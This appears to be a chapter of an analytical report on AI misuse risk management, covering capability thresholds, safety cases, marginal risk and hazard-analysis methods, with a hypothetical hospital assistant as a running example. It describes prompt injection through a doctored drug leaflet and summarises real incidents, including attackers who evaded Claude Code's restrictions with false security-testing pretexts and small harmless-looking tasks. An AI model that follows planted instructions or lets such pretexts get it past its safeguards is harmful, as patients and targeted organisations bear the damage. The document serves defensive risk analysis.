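A fail-safe design puts the system into a safe state when something looks wrong. If the leaflet and an independent dosing table disagree, the assistant could stop drafting and pass the patient's message to a clinician. This works well for an occasional fault, but an attacker could cause such disagreements on purpose and leave clinicians with thousands of messages. Patients who urgently need a blood thinner would then have to wait, so passing messages to clinicians is safe only if the hospital has enough staff to handle them.

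A simple way to detect misuse is to send the assistant the same test message every morning from an invented patient whose correct dose the company knows. If the draft changes, someone can investigate before real patients are hurt. The company doesn't have to predict who might attack or how, but the test would miss an instruction that affects only patients over 80 unless the invented patient is also over 80. The company could also check random drafts at unpredictable times, which makes the checks harder for an attacker to avoid.

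In a staged release, the company would start with one ward, expand to one hospital and then supply the rest. Accidental problems usually show up early, because the first patients make many of the same requests as later ones. An attacker may wait until the assistant serves every hospital, when a working attack would do more damage. A first month without problems is therefore much better evidence about accidents than about attacks. The stages still help if the company keeps the old prescribing process running, because the company can return to that process after an attack.

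Few projects need all of these strategies. Gutfraind and Bier suggest narrowing the catalogue to a few dozen by considering how much damage a failure would do, what resources the project has and whether anyone is likely to attack it. They also asked a language model to match strategies to the parts of a system. Its suggestions were usually infeasible or too complex, but some were interesting enough for an engineer to develop.

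There is little evidence yet of how well the catalogue works for AI. Gutfraind and Bier report one earlier project, which tried to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in a system that answered from a document library. The project's reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and it had already considered or used another 31%. These figures are opinions about the strategies, not a measured fall in errors, and the project did not consider attackers.

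Adding more strategies doesn't always make a system safer. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems cost money, add complexity and can create new ways to fail, as they did in the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Researchers need experiments to find out how well layers of defence stop a determined attacker.

### Fixing the attacker to be withstood

Nuclear security uses a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It typically covers how many attackers there are, what weapons and tools they carry, how well trained they are and whether an insider helps them. An authority sets the design basis threat, and the site's operator designs and tests protection against it. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) considered whether the US Department of Energy should add to this approach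 at its nuclear weapons sites.

The committee concluded that measuring security risks more precisely would not solve the department's problem. It found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies a creative adversary might use or the probability of each. A design basis threat partly avoids this difficulty because it specifies attackers' resources without specifying how they will use them.

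A regulator could write an attacker description for the medication assistant. The attacker might be an outsider with a month, $10,000, every published jailbreak, an ordinary patient's account and control of one website from which the hospital copies leaflets, but no help from staff. A test team would have the same resources and try to get a dangerous order drafted, signed and sent to the pharmacy. This description is more specific than the security levels for industrial plants, which use terms such as "moderate resources" to describe attackers.

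If the team gets through, the protection has failed. If it finds no way through, that is weaker evidence that the protection works than it would be for a guarded building, where a team can check every wall and door. The regulator would also have to update the description and repeat the tests whenever a newly published jailbreak made attacks easier.

### Refusing some uses

Some critics conclude that certain systems shouldn't contain a language model. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that when language models are used to build security infrastructure, their inherent weaknesses conflict with good security practice and with duties under EU law. Ludvigsen suggests adding other systems around the model, following stricter norms than the law requires, and, in certain situations, not using a language model.

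The alternative is often symbolic AI, programs that follow explicit rules and give only the answers those rules allow. Ludvigsen thinks this would reduce most of the weaknesses, although symbolic AI can also have trouble meeting requirements to trace how a system reached its result. Ludvigsen's claim that language models are unfit for all but the simplest programming is outdated, since it relies on studies from 2022 and 2023 and models have improved enormously since. But the argument from unpredictability still holds, because a model can write excellent code and still follow an instruction that somebody planted in a document.

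The hospital could apply this argument to its most dangerous drugs. For blood thinners, patients would fill in a form with fixed choices, and a conventional program would calculate the dose from a table that pharmacists maintain. An instruction planted in a leaflet could then no longer affect the dose. The model could still explain side effects. A wrong answer there can also hurt someone, but it doesn't produce an order. Patients whose problems don't fit the form would have to speak to a clinician, which would take longer.

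Refusing to use a learned model is most useful when the danger comes from manipulation of the model and a simpler program can do the same job. It does much less to stop someone who invents a sleep disorder to get a sedative, because they can lie on a form as easily as in a message.

### How much protection is enough

A defender who ignores frequencies can often still find the best way to spend a fixed budget, as the hospital group did when it protected both targets. Deciding how large the budget should be is much harder. Suppose an extra check by a pharmacist costs 60,000 dollars a year and would prevent 240,000 dollars of harm in each attack. The check pays for itself if attacks happen more than once every four years. The hospital therefore has to judge whether attacks are more or less common than that, though it doesn't need an exact frequency.

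Containment sometimes makes even this judgement unnecessary. If the worst possible result of an attack is a day of delayed prescriptions, the hospital may be able to accept it however often it happens, though twenty overdoses would be hard to accept even once. Gutfraind and Bier expect developers to move towards estimated frequencies as data accumulate, because those estimates may show which protections are worth their cost.

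Under a design basis threat, protection is enough if it defeats a specified attacker. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether to include attackers such as a bribed pharmacist or a team with a million dollars, and usually leaves one out because he seems too unlikely or too expensive to stop. The method therefore still depends on a judgement about likelihood, made once for everyone and often without a number. At a nuclear site, a public authority writes the specification and the operator has to meet it. An AI developer that chooses which attackers its own model must withstand also pays for the protection, so it has a reason to choose weak ones.

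## Capability thresholds and safety cases

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models test for dangerous abilities because they can't list everything that millions of users might ask them to do. Far fewer abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, and a company can test for those. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the company has to assume that somebody will ask it to. Without that ability, it hardly matters how many beginners want such a weapon or how they word their questions.

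A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer promises particular safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster.

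### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one when a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists who could otherwise do the work.

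At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. At the higher threshold, it plans to cover a wider range of requests with protections that are at least as strong.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation.

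The companies don't all track the same dangers. For example, Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. The categories a company chooses are also a list of misuses, in much broader terms, and can leave some out. A company that tests whether its chatbot helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks may never test whether it explains how to drug someone.

A company also needs warning before a model reaches a threshold, because a better training method or more computing power can quickly make the model more capable. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some early tests also left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts,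 even though a real attacker would try more than once. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had missed much.

### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

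OpenAI had already changed its work by then, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was keeping its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, and that many research projects using Astra would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a new monitoring system, which adds about 20% to computing costs, is now mandatory for the most capable training runs. OpenAI took these steps without estimating how many people might use Astra for attacks, which is a considerable advantage of thresholds.

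Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. This threshold matters for misuse because Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach it should be able to argue that even teams backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

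The review appeared on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report published with the model and dated 9 November, this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's rate of progress. But a threshold should be triggered by something that has already happened, and this one depended on a forecast.

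### Inability and safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For misuse, an AI developer can argue either that the model cannot give dangerous help or that its safeguards are good enough.

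An inability argument covers every jailbreak and every user, even a thief who copies the model and removes its restrictions, because the model can't give anyone dangerous help. However, the developer has to show that nobody could get more out of the model than its own testers did, which becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it wanted.

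Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and the safety case then depends on how much effort people will put into getting around them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents such a case for a hypothetical company.

### A safeguards case, claim by claim

The case supports one overall claim, that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold $T$. $T$ is a limit on expected harm, such as deaths per year, so it differs from a capability threshold. The company has to defend five further claims:

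| Claim | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant adds to this risk only by helping novices along one known route |
| Reaction | The company can correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards $T$ |
| Caution | Its tests and risk model don't underestimate the risk over the coming month |
| Level | The estimated risk is below $T$ |
| Duration | The safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as people use the assistant |

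The scope claim defines the threat model. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These limits make the analysis manageable, but they exclude trained chemists who intend harm. The company would need a separate argument to show that the assistant doesn't help them.

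For the caution claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the company pays a red team to try to get round the safeguards. The company grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and records how many requests each tester gets the model to fulfil in a given amount of time.

Account bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the company measures the delay from bans separately. It tells a tester when a ban would have happened and adds the time a second team needed to get a new account to the tester's total. If getting a new account takes 10 hours, the company adds 30 hours for a tester who would have been banned three times.

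These results err on the side of caution only if the requests resemble those of real users, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The testers must also be more capable on average than novices, have similar resources to them, and have good incentives. Companies can work on this last condition. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a goal of matching the jailbreak-finding ability of all its outside bounty hunters combined, at least for its biological weapons classifiers.

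### From hours of effort to expected harm

The company then has to convert effort into risk. It estimates how long novices would keep trying and how likely they are to succeed in that time. If $N$ people make an attempt each year, a share $w_g$ of them give up after time $t_g$, and $s(t_g)$ is the chance of succeeding within that time, a simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{successes per year} = N \sum_g w_g \, s(t_g)$$

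Suppose 100 novices a year attempt some large-scale crime, and getting past an AI assistant's safeguards takes two months. Someone who gives up after one month gets no help from the assistant. Someone willing to spend three months has one month left to use it, and someone willing to spend a year has ten.

| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance without the assistant | Chance with an unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
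|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.4% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The unprotected assistant adds 1.9 successful crimes a year and the protected one adds 0.4. If $T$ is 0.5, the company can release the protected version. The safeguards work best against the 70 people who give up early but hardly slow the five most persistent, who now account for almost two-thirds of the expected crimes.

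The answer therefore depends heavily on the number of persistent people. If there were 15 instead of five, the protected assistant would add 0.9 crimes a year, well above $T$, with the same safeguards and test results. The company has to rely on experts to estimate how many persistent people there are, as the cyber misuse study did.

### Monitoring and reaction time

The estimate can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore include three rules: the company doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds $T$, it keeps testing after release, and it responds before the risk passes $T$, perhaps by repairing a safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The red team also watches social media and black markets for new methods, and the company may buy a jailbreak if a novice could afford it.

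One month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a company needs to notice a problem and fix it. In the example above, suppose $T$ limits the total for a year and the safeguards fail completely for one month. The assistant then adds

$$\frac{11 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 1.9}{12} \approx 0.53$$

crimes, which is too many. If the company could restore the safeguards in half a month, the total would be about 0.46, below the limit. So the company can't judge its safeguards by test results alone, because the time it takes to repair them also affects whether it meets the limit.

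This calculation assumes that the repair ends the extra risk, but someone who saved useful answers during the bad month can still use them afterward. The argument also requires the company to control access. Clymer and colleagues leave out models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can download. A company can't restrict access to downloaded copies or update their safeguards after release.

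### How much risk is acceptable

Someone still has to choose $T$. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British safety regulators generally treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most a member of the public should face from an industrial activity, and about 1 in a million as low enough to be broadly acceptable.

Between those figures, an operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator has to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a measure costs 1.2 million pounds a year and prevents 1 million pounds of harm, the operator would normally still have to adopt it.

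ALARP could help with misuse because some measures, such as a daily limit on sedative orders, are so cheap that a company could hardly justify leaving them out, even without a precise estimate of what they prevent. But safeguards also burden honest users, and ALARP doesn't make it any easier to weigh a biologist's blocked research question against a small reduction in the chance of an attack.

A capability threshold determines when a company has to act, but not how much risk is acceptable afterwards. Suppose one model is just below a threshold and has 100 million users, while another is just above it and has 1,000 users whom the company has checked. The weaker model could easily cause more harm, but a company that considers only whether a model crosses the threshold would still spend most of its effort on the stronger one.

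### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Judging releases by marginal risk is attractive when several companies sell similar models, because withholding one of them may protect nobody. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in its original policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

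Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

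OpenAI allows for something similar. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released one like it. According to The Decoder, any change OpenAI makes to its requirements in response to a rival must not increase the overall level of risk.

Marginal reasoning can hide a large risk, however. Suppose there would be 10 attacks a year without AI, and 30 if attackers could use either of two equally capable models from different companies. Withdrawing one model would prevent no attacks, because the attackers would use the other. Both companies could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though their models together cause 20 extra attacks a year.

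Risk can also build up one release at a time. If every release may add 10% to the current number of attacks, the total after eight releases is

$$10 \times 1.1^8 \approx 21$$

attacks a year, more than double the starting figure. None of the eight companies broke the rule, because each new release raised the baseline for the next one.

A fixed baseline for measuring a model's added risk doesn't rise as other models are released. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, a baseline that doesn't rise when a second plant is built. The drawback is that a company may have to withhold a model that attackers could easily replace, so it helps to also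 measure the risk the model adds given the models already available.

Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution, the marginal risk, is small. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, both the company's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for the company to hide a growing total risk, but they don't limit that risk.

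### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that AI developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without much of the engineering behind it. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests, such as firing birds into the engine, provide only part of the argument for its safety. AI developers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found no problem serious enough to rule that out.

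Critics also point to gaps in the reasoning of safety cases. In one published case for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. If a model fails 50 hacking puzzles, that is evidence that it lacks the skills they test, but someone still has to argue that a real attack needs those skills. Without such reasoning, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

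Starting a safety case during development matters a great deal for misuse. A company could leave some dangerous biology out of the training data, which would count as safe design in ISO's order of risk controls. A classifier that blocks questions about that biology is a guard, which ranks lower. A company that begins its safety case after training has already decided whether to leave the material out, perhaps without recording why.

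In their April 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues make the broader criticism that new safety practices for the most capable models often don't match established risk management, and may even undermine it. Established standards start with a system's boundaries, its likely users and criteria for acceptable risk, but a capability test skips much of this. For example, a test can show that a model is able to exploit software flaws without identifying whose software is at risk or what happens when that software fails, so the hazard is left unstated.

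The boundary of the system is also unclear, because a company may test a model by itself while customers use it with web access, stored passwords and other programs.

Developers have partly answered these objections. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, so it has replaced its fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers make strong arguments for safety. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months that connects its models' abilities with ways of causing harm, existing safeguards and the remaining risk. Such a report is much closer to what safety engineers want than a list of test scores.

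OpenAI has also extended its safeguards to stages before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it committed to stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research and internal use as well as release. The example safety case also continues after release, because the company has to keep testing its safeguards.

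The companies still judge their own arguments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk report is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust can also request it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

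### Who has to foresee misuse

A single company rarely controls every step from training to use. For the medication assistant, an AI developer trains the language model, another company builds the assistant around it, and hospitals use it. The developer can study jailbreaks across thousands of products but may know nothing about drug leaflets. The assistant's maker knows where the leaflets come from, and the hospital knows whether clinicians read the drafts.

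Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause. The Act lets the European Commission fine these developers from August 2026.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks in particular, which are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and leave a safety margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four subjects. None of the four clearly covers someone who obtains a sedative to drug another person, so the assistant's developer still has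 to foresee that kind of misuse.

In the United States, NIST has written voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, on the misuse of general-purpose models. The second draft, from January 2025, is mainly for model developers but also considers other companies in the supply chain. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for those risks before training it, and judge the risks against what people could do without the model.

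The risk management profile for general-purpose AI from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, divides the work more directly. The profile, also voluntary and updated in January 2025, recommends that an organisation take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the chain. The model's developer would then test how easily planted text can change the model's behaviour, and the assistant's maker would decide which drugs the model can access.

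That division still leaves no one assigned to test the model together with the leaflet library. The developer can't test a library it has never seen, and the hospital may assume that the maker has already tested it. Of the three, only the maker has both parts before the assistant goes on sale, so it is in the best position to test them together.

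## Whether misuse can be listed in advance

The medication assistant's maker will test the model against a doctored leaflet only if somebody there thinks of that attack. Hazard analysis depends on this kind of foresight. Its users assume that a competent team can find the important routes to harm before release.

Engineers who want to extend the safety standards expect later incidents to match misuses that a good team listed, or easily could have listed, in advance. Defenders of STPA, which starts from dangerous system states, expect only that a team will name those states, even if it can't name everything that leads to them. Sceptics expect attackers to use methods that nobody listed. The National Research Council's 2011 committee on nuclear weapons sites came close to this view when it found no comprehensive basis for defining what a creative adversary might do.

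These people often disagree because they have different lists in mind:

| What the team lists | Examples for the medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Types of harm | An overdose, a missed treatment, a bystander drugged with a prescribed sedative |
| Types of attack | A planted instruction, a stolen password, an invented illness |
| Successful inputs | The exact sentence that makes this version of the model draft 50 mg instead of 5 mg |

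A team could complete the first list in a week and never get far with the third.

### Finding threats with a catalogue in hand

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well people draw up the second list using STRIDE, the checklist of six kinds of threat. Over two years, 41 final-year master's students, in ten teams, applied it to a system for publishing newspapers online. Each team had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue that divides the six kinds of threat into more specific ones. The students attended three lectures and a four-hour lab session, and had about ten days to finish.

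Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, usually about 60, and compared each team's report with them. They used two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all threats reported}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all threats that applied}}$$

Average precision was 81%, so most of what the teams wrote was right. Average recall was only 36%.

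| | Correct threats | Missed threats | Incorrect threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten teams | 21.1 | 38.7 | 4.9 |
| Team that found the most | 53 | 2 | 15 |
| Team that found the fewest | 8 | 52 | 7 |

Every missed threat was in the catalogue the teams were using, and a team needed to give only one example of each, so the teams didn't fail for lack of imagination. Scandariato and colleagues thought the number of entries had overwhelmed the teams. Teams that worked longer did not find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

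In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had logins and access controls. Their recall was 31%, so the first result wasn't limited to an unprotected design.

The study can't show whether analysts would think of a new attack. The experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team that invented a realistic attack outside the catalogue would have scored lower on precision.

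A company could ask several teams to work separately and then combine their lists. If each team missed 64% of the threats independently of the others, four teams together would miss $0.64^4 \approx 17\%$. Real teams would probably miss more, because they tend to struggle with the same parts of the catalogue. In the experiment, the teams on average overlooked almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

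Recall also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a catastrophic one. In an industrial case study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019, *Finding Security Threats That Matter*) reported that participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The second group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. A team can evidently focus its search on serious threats, but it then finds fewer of the less serious ones.

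### Different methods, different lists

Safety engineers have run similar comparisons. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. This produced nine reports, three for each method:

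| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner concluded that STPA was the most effective method but also the slowest. Per minute of work, its lead over FMEA in the first column shrinks to about 10%.

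Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the first column recall, but the three averages add up to 100%, probably because they counted a requirement again each time another method produced it. If so, the STPA groups wrote 44% of all the requirements counted, which doesn't show what share of the dangers they found. The second column is a better guide, though it also leaves out any type of requirement that all the groups missed.

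Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used both methods to find hazards in a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, for a total of 30 different ones. Eight appeared only in the FMEA list, and either nine or eleven only in the STPA list, depending on how one counts two broad STPA hazards that each match two narrower FMEA ones.

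A carmaker that used only one of the two methods would have missed at least a quarter of the 30 hazards. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results, which is a fair description of the two totals but not of which hazards each method found.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one list has $n_1$ hazards, the other has $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

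$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{21 \times 22}{13} \approx 36$$

About six hazards are on neither list by this estimate, which Sulaman and colleagues did not make. The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but a hazard that is obscure to one team is usually obscure to the next. It also assumes that the lists are independent, but the STPA list came from an earlier study that Sulaman had led. A few obscure hazards may matter little for accidents if they seldom arise, but an attacker may prefer them because nobody has put controls in place against them.

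### Adding threat modelling to STPA

Some researchers have tried to fill the gaps in one method with another. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, began with an STPA-Sec analysis of an autonomous boat, a three-metre model of a planned ship. They then added five kinds of threat modelling and counted the new threats that each one brought to light:

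| Addition to STPA-Sec | New threats |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse each function) | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Diagram of the operating process | 1 |
| Diagram of social relationships and services | 0 |

Most of the five threats from the data-flow diagram concerned unencrypted communication between the boat's components. This supports the objection that STPA-Sec can miss information that plays no direct part in control.

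Torkildson and colleagues then repeated the analysis with security first and identified more communications that needed protection. They recommend this order, but their evidence for it is weak. They already knew the boat from their first analysis, so they might have found more the second time in either order. They also did all the analyses themselves and had no independent list of threats to check their results against.

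Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues combined STPA with STRIDE in *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (2021), partly because an earlier method had left out confidentiality. They demonstrated the combination on a home energy-storage system but did not test whether it finds more than other methods.

These studies give good reason to use more than one method, but no evidence that any combination would identify every possible misuse.

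### Learned systems and the people who assess them

The systems in these experiments were mostly conventional. Where one included a camera, as the car did, the analysts treated object detection as a part that sends a right or wrong signal, so they did not have to list what might fool a trained model. The 2026 study of SAMD, the tool that looks for ways to feed medical devices false data, covered devices that use machine learning. But it measured how well the tool selected and used published vulnerabilities, so it also started from an existing list.

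In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 AI practitioners from six companies about the safety methods FMEA and STPA between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed how they might apply each one to a machine learning system they had assessed.

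The respondents were asked about social and ethical risks in general, such as unfair treatment, not about misuse. At the time, they mostly started by mapping possible harms through literature searches, brainstorming and internal lists of questions. They liked the structure of both methods. They could easily name individual failure modes but doubted that they could find all of them. Several also wondered how either method would work for a system with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model.

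Participants' doubts about adoption mostly concerned the companies. Product teams earn credit for launches, which assessments can delay, and some review programmes were optional. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants knew procedures like FMEA better than STPA, and wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before trying it. The student experiments provide a little of that evidence, but only for train doors and brakes.

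Rismani and colleagues recorded first impressions after a few minutes of explanation, so their study can't show how well either method works on a learned system. They also held the interviews before general-purpose chatbots became widely popular, but the reluctance they found may have lasted. In a 2025 review of safety frameworks, Mylius found no systematic method of hazard analysis in what the leading developers had published.

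### Misuse of deployed systems

Another test is to take attacks that really happened and ask whether anyone had published the route beforehand.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter. Within a day, users had manipulated it into posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this attack. About ten years earlier, researchers had written about corrupting systems that learn from their users. As in the STRIDE experiment, a competent team missed a type of attack that had already been published.

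In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and demand money for not publishing it. Data theft and extortion are old crimes, and the usual steps of a break-in were already in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyber attacks.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a larger case, a spying campaign it had detected that September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into small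 tasks that looked harmless.

This route was also mostly familiar. ATT&CK covered the intrusion steps, and NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 covered ways of getting around a model's restrictions. False pretexts were a well-known form of jailbreak. But a catalogue of steps doesn't show how much labour each step takes, and the campaign's most important new feature was the labour it saved.

| Case | Type of harm | Was the type of attack already in print? | What the published entries left open |
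|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Abusive messages | Yes, in research papers | Whether users could do it to this chatbot within a day |
| Extortion, 2025 | Data theft and blackmail | Yes, in ATT&CK | How many victims one criminal could reach with an AI agent |
| Espionage, 2025 | Theft of secrets | Yes, in ATT&CK and NIST's taxonomy | How much of the work an AI agent could do |

Even when a misuse listed in advance later occurs, its danger may have been misjudged. The cyber misuse study that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 included spying by a leading state's best unit among its nine scenarios. They estimated that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage. The study concerned a weapons maker, so the espionage campaign doesn't refute that figure, but it makes a reduction look doubtful.

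A broad entry is also easy to match to an incident in hindsight. "Jailbreak" covers every input that gets round a model's restrictions, so no future jailbreak can fall outside the category. A more useful test is whether the entry would have helped a defender choose a control. An entry on false claims of authorisation does fairly well, because it could lead a defender to check who a customer is before allowing security work. "Hostile text of unknown form" fails because it gives a defender no basis for choosing a control.

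### What developers' reports leave out

Developers can report only the misuse they notice, and they often look for it with programs built around known types of attack. This makes the list of known types look more complete than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 campaigns use familiar methods and 20 use new ones. If a developer catches and reports 40 of the familiar campaigns but only one of the new ones, a reader would conclude that about 98% of misuse is familiar, when the true figure is 80%.

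Developers also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI has published reports on malicious use since 2024, and in October 2025 it wrote that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up methods they already had. A company might prefer to publish such cases because they are less alarming, or unusual ones because they attract attention, and outsiders can't tell which preference is stronger.

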